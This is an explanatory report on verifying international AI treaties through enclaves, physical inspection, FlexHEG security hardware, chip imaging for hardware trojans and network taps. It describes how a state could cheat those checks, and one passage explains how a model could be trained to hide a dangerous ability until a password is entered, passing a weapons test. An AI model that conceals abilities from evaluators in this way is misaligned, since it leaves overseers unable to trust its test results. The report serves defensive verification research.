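Instead of waiting for a simpler measuring device, two states could keep the enclaves that AI chips already have and surround them with nuclear-style inspection. Harack and colleagues propose this as the first of two approaches to verification. The prover's enclaves would record what they computed, while inspectors and sensors watched for tampering. A separate data centre on neutral ground, which both states would help to build, would then check the records. (The other approach takes its records from network equipment instead of from the AI chips.)

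The aim is what Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can see what the prover computed, but the prover can later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this, though they think current hardware could come close.

### One training run from plan to result

Suppose a treaty bans certain data on biological weapons from AI training and requires every large new model to pass a weapons test. A training run would go through five steps:

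1. The prover writes a training plan. It contains the data, the code, the settings, and either the starting weights or the source of random numbers that will produce them. The prover sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each part.
2. The prover trains the model inside enclaves. As the attested software runs, it issues further commitments to the data it reads and to snapshots of the weights. The prover keeps the full record, called the training transcript.
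3. The prover encrypts the plan and the transcript and sends them to the neutral data centre. The verifier sends its secret test questions there, also encrypted.
4. Enclaves in the neutral data centre decrypt the files and compare them with the commitments. If the prover has replaced a single training file, the hashes won't match. The software then searches the data for banned material, repeats parts of the training to confirm that this plan produced this model, and puts the test questions to the model.
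5. Both states receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes everything else.

| | Prover sees | Verifier sees | Neutral enclaves see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan and transcript | Everything | Commitments only | Everything, until deletion |
| Test questions | Nothing | Everything | Everything, until deletion |
| Checking software | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Results | Everything | Everything | Everything |

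A plain hash could reveal a setting that has only a few possible values, because the verifier could hash each value and look for a match. The prover can prevent this by hashing the setting together with a secret random number.

The transcript may be very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, so 1,000 snapshots would take up 2,000 TB. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 44 hours.

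If the checks come only after training, the prover may already be using a forbidden model by the time it fails them. One remedy is to check the training plan before training starts. Another is to have the enclaves encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each state, so that the prover can't use the model until the verifier releases its key. Harack and colleagues expect this to keep the prover cooperative, since it would otherwise lose an expensive model. But a verifier could also withhold its key to delay a rival's use of a model that complies with the treaty, so the treaty would need a deadline for objections.

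Harack and colleagues warn that the scheme can't by itself verify the work of models that use outside tools, because a model with internet access can send data out and bring data in. Many AI services now depend on internet access.

### Guarding against physical attack

Cloud companies already keep intruders away from their servers, and here the verifier would get similar protection against the prover's own staff.

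Inspectors would confirm that the building, machines and wiring match the agreed plans, then seal the equipment and install cameras and other sensors, such as microphones, radar and accelerometers (which detect movement). They would return to oversee repairs, make random checks or investigate suspicions. The sensors would have to sign their data, as the seismometers in the Soviet Union would have done.

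These measures work well against an interposer. A technician has to shut down a server and open it to fit the board, which would break a seal and appear on camera. In the earlier example of 13 interposers among 1,250 servers, opening 50 servers at random had about a 41 per cent chance of finding one. Seals and cameras would cover all 1,250 servers all the time, including during installation.

Liveness pings provide evidence that doesn't depend on the cameras. Every few seconds, the verifier sends each device a random number, which the device signs with its own key and returns. At one ping every five seconds, a server that was down for five minutes would miss 60 in a row. If the approved virtual machine had to produce the answers, pings would also expose a prover that switched every chip to hidden work for 14.4 minutes a day, because each chip would miss about 173 pings.

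Like attestation reports, pings are worthless if the prover has copied the device's key. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing the hardware in front of inspectors.

AI chips also break down often, and each broken one would stop responding. If 5 per cent of 10,000 GPUs needed replacing each year, inspectors would have to attend about ten replacements a week. The prover could reduce visits by keeping sealed spares in the racks or leaving broken chips in place for a while.

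### The other attacks that chip makers exclude

Guards can stop someone from placing an antenna or a power probe next to a server to pick up a side channel. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between other equipment and each pod (a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips). But the SKYFALL attack on AMD processors worked through the hypervisor, so a prover could use a similar attack without anyone entering the room.

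The verifier's sensors can also create a side channel. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that 1,000 power readings a second can reveal data from a GPU even when it is in confidential mode. They consider total power use over longer periods much safer to share. The two sides would have to agree on readings detailed enough to show tampering but too coarse to expose the model.

The proposal also guards against network attacks, such as the extraction of AMD's root seed, with a digital perimeter that no data can cross unnoticed. The data centre could have no outside connection, or it could send all traffic through equipment that records it or encrypts it with both states' keys. The perimeter would have to include the management network, and inspectors would also need to watch for commands from inside the building.

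NVIDIA also excludes harmful software from the model's provider, which under a treaty is the prover. Both states would review the software that issues the commitments, so the prover could not easily build in a switch that turned them off. The model itself is harder to check. A prover could train it to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password. The model would then pass the weapons test even though every commitment was accurate. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled people with full access could reliably find such a password without extensive experiments.

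Two other exclusions from NVIDIA's threat model are easier to deal with. The first is a corrupt administrator of the service that checks attestation reports. The neutral data centre could run that service and require both states to approve any change. The second is the prover cutting the power to its machines, but inspectors stationed nearby could examine them within hours.

### What guards can't see

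Guards and cameras detect changes made after the inspectors arrive, but a hidden function may have been built into the chip at the factory. The prover could activate it with data the prover is allowed to send. For example, a chip might skip a commitment whenever a certain pattern appeared in the training data. The guards and cameras would have no tampering to detect, and the server would still answer every ping correctly.

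Opening a few chips doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A random sample is also unlikely to include an altered chip if the prover needs only one, for instance to steal the verifier's test questions.

The digital perimeter makes it harder, but not impossible, for a hidden function to send out stolen data. A chip could hide a message in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, where it would look like noise.

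Someone could misuse a vendor's root key, or any copies the vendor keeps of the chips' secret seeds, from an office far from the guarded building. With the seeds, a prover could run forbidden software on a listed server while a computer elsewhere signed the server's reports and answered its pings, and the server would look normal on camera.

### The neutral data centre

The prover doesn't want its model on the verifier's territory, and the verifier has the same concern about its test questions, so Harack and colleagues propose that a third country or an international body host the checks. Both states would inspect and monitor the site, and nothing could enter or leave without both states' agreement. Either might also have the right to wipe the computers' memory if it feared an attack.

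Commercial enclaves fit an inspected and guarded data centre better than the prover's data centre because the guarded site's operator is not the party under suspicion. Both states are in much the same position as the hospital that rents a cloud server. The site would also need fewer chips, so inspectors could examine each one more closely. If the chips were American, however, China would still have to trust an American vendor.

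Each state would also have to trust the other's tests. The prover can read the checking software but not the verifier's secret questions, so the verifier could use them to find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A pass-or-fail result limits how much each test reveals, but a long series of tests could still reveal a lot.

Human assessors could examine cases that the software can't resolve. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessors send only a yes or no out of the building for each case, perhaps even by a flag that people outside can see. But the assessors would still remember what they saw, so at the extreme they might have to live in isolation for years, which the proposal describes as unworkable in most situations.

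Cutting the site off from all networks would protect its secrets, but the two governments would have no live sensor data to confirm that nobody was tampering with it. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that such a site is possible, and call this a major crux for AI verification. They also suggest building several in different countries, so that no host could gain leverage by threatening to close the only one.

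### Doubts about existing chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more cautious about the chips themselves. They consider enclaves a promising way to test a rival's model and confirm that it is the one in use. But they doubt that existing AI chips can withstand a well-resourced state, because the chips have had too little real-world testing to justify confidence. If the chips have flaws that cannot be fixed, secure evaluations could be several years away.

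They wrote this before TEE.fail and DDRop, which showed that current server processors do have flaws that no update can fix. Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to be able to get around on-chip security until research advances, and say that insecure chips may need replacing.

As a stopgap, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors watch the developer run its tests, or run tests themselves with access to the code. More generally, they argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Guarding a flawed enclave is one example. It exposes fewer of the prover's secrets than letting inspectors read the code, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker.

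To address such doubts, Harack and colleagues propose running both of their approaches at once, with separate keys and hardware. If a prover has a 20 per cent chance of defeating one system and a 5 per cent chance of defeating the other, its chance of defeating both is 1 per cent. A flaw in NVIDIA's or AMD's design would not be enough by itself to hide a violation.

That figure is correct only if the two systems fail independently, but both rely on the neutral data centre and on the same inspections. Suppose the prover has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting the neutral data centre and so defeating both systems. Its overall chance of success is then about 11 per cent, not 1 per cent. A second neutral site might therefore be a better use of money than a third kind of sensor.

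A second system also cannot protect secrets that the first one leaks. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the prover's model, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. The prover may therefore resist additions that would reassure the verifier.

### Cost, intrusion and time

The scheme uses chips already on sale, so the states would not have to wait for a new generation. Older GPUs without a confidential mode would need some other form of verification. The main new costs would be the neutral data centre, the sensors and a permanent inspectorate.

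An inspector learns little by walking past rows of AI servers but may learn a great deal by walking through a weapons plant, so Harack and colleagues advise states to start now on building AI data centres away from sensitive sites.

For military AI, whose location may itself be secret, they tentatively suggest data centres in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal a container, and the prover would then move it to a place the verifier didn't know. The container's accelerometers could still reveal its location, because a verifier could set off small tremors in several places and note when each one reached them.

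Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a wider, more robust system would take one to three years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to four years for one use of enclaves alone, proving that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model. The one-year figure seems plausible only if both states accept chips with known flaws and rely on guards to keep the prover from exploiting those flaws. If they insist on new chips, it will take much longer.

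### Pilots up to late 2026

Researchers have tried one part of the scheme, testing a finished model inside an enclave. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they tested an open-source model, standing in for one of Anthropic's own, on a set of biology questions in an NVIDIA H100 enclave.

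OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot in which the non-profit AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in GPU enclaves on Google Cloud. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the answers.

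*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on this kind of evaluation, attributes the remaining burden to legal agreements and code review. Under a treaty, both would take longer, because each side would search the other's code for traps. The paper's next milestone is extending the method to clusters of many servers. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

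In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the party under evaluation also controlled the hardware, as a prover would. But Google had agreed to the evaluation and had little reason to attack its own servers. The pilot would have produced the same results even if someone had been recording the memory bus, so its success is not evidence that the enclaves would have resisted an attack.

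Other parts of the scheme are further from use. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), David (in Somerville) judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen later, once better tools were available.

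Baker and colleagues call for more pilots and for red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. To test this proposal, one team could play the prover and try to hide a training run. It would control the building, have the published interposer designs and get months to practise on identical servers. A second team would try to detect the run using only the seals, sensors, pings and commitments that a treaty would allow.

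## FlexHEG: new security hardware in a tamper-responding enclosure

Guards and cameras can keep technicians away from a server, but the verifier still has to trust the circuits and keys that the chip maker put inside it. FlexHEG, a proposed design, would move the security functions to a new chip that both states could examine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

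A FlexHEG device contains an ordinary AI chip, its memory, and a small security chip called the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. An enclosure surrounds all three. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations that may go into one model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the guarantee processors could check this across many chips:

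1. Each AI chip is switched off long enough to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that each chip can send readable data only to other chips on a declared list.
3. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. It attaches this count to all outgoing data, along with the latest counts it has received from other chips.
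4. At the end, a guarantee processor signs a statement that the model took fewer operations than the limit. The statement doesn't reveal the exact number or anything else about the model.

The log keeps a separate count for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. If each chip kept only a running total, chip A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which would perform 1,000 more and send back a total of 3,000. Chip A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reach 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 MB.

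A prover could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay large amounts of incoming data unless an auditor approved the source. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

### Keeping the AI chip outside the trusted part

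NVIDIA's confidential computing mode relies on the GPU to report its own state accurately. A guarantee processor that controls the only path in and out of the AI chip can treat the chip as a black box. Both states then need to examine one small processor instead of a whole GPU, and NVIDIA would not have to reveal its designs. The same processor could also guard chips from other makers, including Chinese ones.

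The guarantee processor can check the AI chip's work by repeating a random part of it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications, but checking one number in the result takes 1,000. If 1 per cent of the numbers in the result are false, checking 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false number and takes 0.03 per cent of the original multiplications.

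How much the verifier has to trust the AI chip depends on where the guarantee processor is. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising early version would replace the network card, which outside companies can already make. But GPUs in the same server or rack can send each other data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so a rack of 72 GPUs could do a lot of hidden work.

The network card could also read the GPU's memory directly if NVIDIA's current confidential mode didn't block such access. Even if NVIDIA allowed it, the data would pass through other components on the way, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify it. Putting the guarantee processor closer to the AI chip would solve much of this problem, but the processor would then have to handle far more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent as much computing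 power as the chip has. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor.

### Who may change the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it. The design therefore includes the earlier idea of replacing a vendor's firmware key with keys held by both states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how states might share the power to approve firmware.

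In the basic version, every major state or bloc has to sign each update. Updates expire, for example after three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules. If the signatories can't agree on the next update, every device locks. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock could therefore disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign, while its own kept working.

One remedy is to let a single state extend the current update. But after both states agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The devices could report which version they were running, though a state could still claim to have lost the chips that didn't report. The approving states could also keep their signing keys in special devices that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions.

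Majority voting would avoid deadlock, but a majority could pass a rule that slowed down only the kind of chip that one state used. The major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason.

The two states could also use FlexHEG only to verify what the chips had done, without letting it block anything. According to the same report, this would probably be more stable than enforcement. If one state cheated, the other could immediately drop its own restrictions, whereas rules enforced by FlexHEG would keep restricting the honest state until it found a way to remove them.

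### A wider threat model

In the FlexHEG threat model, the attacker is a state that owns the device, has hundreds of specialists, and may have helped design or manufacture the security hardware.

| Attack | Commercial enclave | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Recording or altering traffic to memory | Excluded by Intel and AMD | Covered, because the AI chip's memory and the signing key are inside the enclosure |
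| Opening the device | Excluded | Covered, by visible damage or by erasing keys and disabling the chip |
| AI chip maker forges reports | Excluded | Covered if a different party makes and certifies the guarantee processor |
| AI chip maker hides a shutdown function | Excluded | Not prevented |
| Maker of the security hardware adds a backdoor | Excluded | Addressed by open designs, inspection and joint production |

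With FlexHEG, a prover would gain much less from an interposer like the ones used in TEE.fail and DDRop. The prover could still fit one to the server's main memory, but the verifier would no longer rely on the Intel or AMD processor that uses that memory.

FlexHEG reduces the need to trust the chip vendor but doesn't remove it. NVIDIA could still build a GPU that stops working when it receives a particular pattern of data, and the guarantee processor might pass the pattern on without detecting it. States would also have to trust whoever makes the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design could leave the enclosure open to one kind of laser attack, and that such a flaw may be very hard to find.

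### Bank security modules and the first prototypes

No complete FlexHEG device seems to exist yet. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an AI chip's power use in fine detail, which covers only one of the necessary measurements. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the design as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

The closest working technology to FlexHEG is the hardware security module, a small computer in which banks keep the keys that protect card payments and PINs. A thin electrical conductor can run back and forth through the walls of the module's enclosure. Drilling through a wall breaks or disturbs the conductor, and a circuit inside detects the change and erases the keys. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, radiation or voltages, and a battery keeps them working when the module is unplugged.

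Petrie and Aarne counted four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they did so by attacking its software, without breaching the casing. This record is better than that of commercial enclaves, but Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They couldn't estimate the cost per device of doing so.

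A prover that wanted the verifier's test questions might need to open only one device, but hiding a training run on 100 GPUs would take 100 successful attacks if each enclosure held one GPU.

A bank wants its security module to work and will investigate when one fails, whereas a prover may want the module to fail undetected. Manufacturers also publish little about how their defences work. This secrecy may slow down a thief, but two states could hardly agree on an enclosure that only one of them was allowed to understand.

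#### Heat, repairs and false alarms

AI chips are much harder to enclose than bank modules because a single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use to insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

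Repairs are another problem, since opening the enclosure would trigger its defences. One large enclosure is easier to build than many small ones, but it is more likely to contain a broken chip. At the 5 per cent yearly failure rate used earlier, an enclosure with eight GPUs has about a 34 per cent chance of at least one failure each year. With 72 GPUs, the chance is about 97 per cent, so the enclosure would need built-in spares.

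The two states would also have to decide how drastic the response should be. Erasing the keys protects secrets but leaves a working GPU that the prover might use elsewhere. A large capacitor could destroy the GPU as well by sending a damaging surge through it, or a small charge of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot, could melt part of it. If one device in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a data centre with 10,000 devices would lose ten a year. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

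An enclosure that shows damage may be enough for verification alone, if inspectors check it. It would not need a battery or a destructive charge. Petrie and Aarne think a version for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years.

### Building a processor that both states trust

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves in a treaty is that hardware is hard to audit. A guarantee processor would be easier to audit because it could be small and its whole design could be public. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra. Open security chips like these are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks.

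A published design can still contain deliberate weaknesses. Many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that experts from both sides review every design choice and ask for the reason behind it. A suspicious state might still insist on designing the chip jointly from the start. Joint design would matter most for the enclosure, since mathematical proofs can check a processor's logic much better than they can check a physical barrier.

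#### Older manufacturing processes

The two states could make the processor using an older manufacturing process, whose larger features are easier to examine under a microscope. Older processes are also available in more countries, so neither side would need to depend on the other's most advanced factories.

Chips made with an old manufacturing process are slower. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, although they think less computing power could be workable, and to encrypt 800 gigabits of network traffic per second. A chip made with an old process would struggle with either task. A possible compromise is to put the keys, the update rules and the signing on a small chip made with an old process and leave the encryption to a faster chip, but the verifier would then have to examine both.

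Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Its regular structure may make alterations easier to spot. The two states could also load a different but equivalent arrangement each time, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't know which part of the chip would later hold the keys.

#### Two processors and a shared factory

Each bloc could also supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. The two processors would perform the same steps, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. As with reports signed by two vendors, each state would have to trust only its own chip. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection against tampering by either side, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc. This might raise the overhead from about 5 per cent of the device's cost to about 10 per cent.

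The outputs can only match if neither processor adds its own random numbers. Encryption and many signature methods need random numbers, so the two processors would have to generate them together. Either bloc could also shut down its rival's devices by designing its processor to give an occasional wrong answer. With three processors, the device could follow the majority.

If the states preferred a single design, they could supervise its production together. Staff from each bloc would watch the factory, and some machines could be locked so that they could not make any other chip without authorisation. The finished processors would be tested at randomly chosen sites, shipped in tamper-evident packaging, and delivered to randomly chosen customers. About one device in 1,000 would go to a laboratory for detailed examination, including a comparison of the chip with its design.

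### Comparing a chip with its design

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a comparison detects hardware trojans in real chips. These are malicious changes to a chip's circuits that might, for example, leak a key or shut the chip down on command.

Designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. One team created ten differences between each of four chips and its design file by adding or replacing cells. A second team had to find them. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the design. Puschner and colleagues report these results:

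| Manufacturing process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and it supports using an older process. The only changes the team missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust or debris caused many of the several hundred false alarms, which an analyst could check by eye.

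The chips were small, however. The examined area of the 28 nm chip was just under 1 square millimetre. At the same rate, a guarantee processor of 10 square millimetres would take about 16 days to photograph, and an H100, at 814 square millimetres, about three and a half years. The H100's features are also much finer. Photographing a whole GPU is therefore impractical, but photographing a small processor made on an older process is feasible.

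The experiment also relied on the original design being trustworthy. A matching photograph can show that the factory followed the design file, but it can't reveal a backdoor that someone put in the file.

### Changes that a photograph can miss

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same photographs, is more encouraging in some ways and less in others. Its improved method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell, found all the changes on all four chips, including the three that the first team had missed.

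But in all four processes, they also found pairs of cells that looked the same, or almost the same, and did different things. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. If the first cell kept outsiders from using a chip's debugging port, replacing it with the second would open the port, and the photograph would still match the design.

Dorschel and colleagues showed the danger by designing a backdoor that gives an ordinary program full control of Ibex, an open processor core. OpenTitan uses the same core, so a saboteur might put a similar backdoor in a guarantee processor.

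Designers can avoid this attack by leaving the look-alike cells out of the chip, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little downside. They also found more of these cells in the 28 nm process than in the older ones, which is another reason to avoid the newest factories.

A hostile factory isn't limited to standard cells and can also change a transistor's doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how it conducts electricity. The altered transistor can stop switching even though its shape and wiring match the design. Special microscope methods can reveal some doping changes, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls this extremely difficult in practice for large, modern chips. Adding a circuit to detect trojans doesn't solve the problem, since the factory can alter that circuit too. Dorschel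 and colleagues conclude that no practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom to cheat.

### What random sampling can establish

Examining a chip this closely destroys it, so no chip in service has been examined this way. X-ray imaging doesn't damage the chip, but X-ray methods with enough resolution have so far needed a particle accelerator. Harack and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical.

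The verifier therefore has to draw conclusions from a random sample, as inspectors of warhead detectors do. But a careful saboteur would alter only a few chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes how a factory could do this by using a separate mask, the template for printing circuits, for a small part of a batch.

With one device in 1,000 going to the laboratory, the chance of examining at least one altered device is as follows:

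| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1% |

As with the warhead detectors, the laboratory must also recognise the alteration. If no microscope in use can show it, the chance of detection is zero, however large the sample is.

Assigning devices to customers at random makes the sample more likely to catch sabotage. Suppose a factory makes a million devices and the prover's data centre receives 10,000 of them. To get about 100 altered devices into the data centre, enough for the hidden training run in the earlier example, the saboteur would have to alter about 10,000 of the million. The sample would then almost certainly include an altered device.

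Stealing a secret is much easier, because one altered device may be enough. If the saboteur alters only 100 devices, the prover has about a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one, but the laboratory has only a 10 per cent chance of examining one. Random sampling can therefore give a verifier reasonable confidence that the prover isn't hiding a large amount of computing, if the alterations are visible, but it protects secrets much less well.

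### Lead time and chips already installed

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data centre construction. No complete prototype existed in April 2026, so the 2027 target now looks unachievable.

Chip makers would need an estimated one to four years to build the hardware into all leading AI chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years would then pass before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

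Older chips would remain a problem even then. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Petrie and Aarne, the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. If that continued and every new chip had a guarantee processor, chips without one would still provide about 8 per cent of the total after three years and 1 per cent after about five and a half. In the example data centre, 1 per cent could hide a training run. The decline would take longer if growth slowed.

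States could register older chips and recall some of them to add the new hardware. The quickest addition would be a guarantee processor in a replacement network card. It suits chips that a prover has owned for years, because the verifier doesn't have to trust the GPU. But a prover can disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the chip. The new enclosure would have to prevent that, and inspectors would need to watch its installation on every server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that their development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that these additions could reach data centres in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. Some researchers would rather stop looking for a chip that both sides trust.

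## Network taps and recomputation without shared trusted chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most complete plan for verification without a chip that both states trust. Simple devices on the network cables would record hashes of all data entering or leaving the AI servers. Later, the prover would have to reveal the data behind a random sample of these hashes, and computers belonging to each state would repeat the work. Each state would have to trust only its own processors and shared parts such as glass fibres, which contain no circuits and are fairly easy to inspect.

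### Records from the network instead of the chip

The draft develops the second of the two approaches that Harack and colleagues proposed. In that approach, network equipment rather than enclaves on the AI chips issues the cryptographic commitments, so it also works with older GPUs. The prover keeps the readable traffic and later submits it to the neutral data centre for checking.

Harack and colleagues prefer a network device that both states trust. If nobody can build one, they suggest installing two independently designed devices that make the same commitments, with only the prover's device keeping the readable traffic. They mention this fallback in a sentence or two, but Cankaya bases the whole system on it. Harack and colleagues also keep enclaves in the neutral data centre to run the checks. Cankaya removes those enclaves too and runs the checks in a sealed room on the prover's own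 site, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre is cheap because text takes up little space. If 10,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged for sending, the total is 32 gigabits a second, which fits on one ordinary 100-gigabit link. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that monitoring these outer links would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre. The GPUs exchange far more data with each other, so the verifier could probably record only random samples of it.

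### One request from the tap to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a model in the declared data centre to translate a letter. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on the only link between the outside world and the servers that handle the request. In Cankaya's design, the following then happens:

1. The request arrives over the tapped link, and the translation goes back the same way. The tap receives both as part of one long stream, mixed with other users' requests and the operators' own traffic.
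2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It doesn't interpret the contents, so it can be a very simple device with no software to attack.
3. The hashes leave over a fibre that delivers the same light to both states. Each state stores them and notes when they arrived.
4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
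5. The prover keeps the readable traffic, along with a manifest that lists which hashes cover which requests.
6. Some time later, the verifier picks a hash at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into the sealed room.
7. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry, and the details needed to repeat the computation.
8. In the room, each state's computer checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the request and the translation, and has the model translate the letter again.
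9. Each computer then checks the rules, for instance whether the model is on the approved list. If the two verdicts agree, the result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it could consist of just the hash that the verifier picked.

A check can also end early in three ways. If the prover can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the new translation differs from the recorded one, the prover may have supplied wrong details or run something else, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two states' computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the states investigate.

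The verifier can recheck old records with better software. A prover's disguise for a forbidden use must therefore withstand future checks as well as current ones, for as long as the treaty requires the prover to keep the recorded traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data the prover would have to store. Its worst case, scaled down to 10,000 GPUs, is about 126 petabytes a year, which would fill about €2.3 million of hard disks. Compression and less wasteful packaging would greatly reduce this.

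They also point out that the verifier could guess very short messages from their hashes, as it could with the settings in a training plan. Many AI services send their answers one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this because it leaves far too many combinations to try.

### Processors that only one side trusts

The verifier has to supply the tap, since a tap made by the prover could hash invented traffic. But the verifier's tap then handles the prover's readable data, and the prover will worry that the tap sends some of that data to the verifier.

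An optical splitter addresses most of this worry. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. The prover puts a splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre and receives everything the verifier receives. A given piece of traffic has only one correct hash, so the prover can compute it and compare it with what the tap sent. Simmons's seismometers used digital signatures for the same purpose, which let the host read everything the sensor sent.

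The tap could still hide a message in the exact timing or wavelength of its light. The prover therefore adds a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, sent on a fixed schedule. Because the prover's device could alter the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's tap.

| Part | Who supplies it | What the other state fears | How the other state checks |
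|---|---|---|---|
| Tap that hashes the traffic | Verifier | It leaks readable data | It gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes |
| Device that re-sends the hashes | Prover | It alters or drops hashes | A splitter returns a copy to the tap |
| One-way link into the sealed room | Either | Data flow back out | The receiving end has no laser, and a splitter would reveal any returning light |
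| Computers in the sealed room | One set from each state | They give a false verdict | Nothing leaves unless both sets agree |

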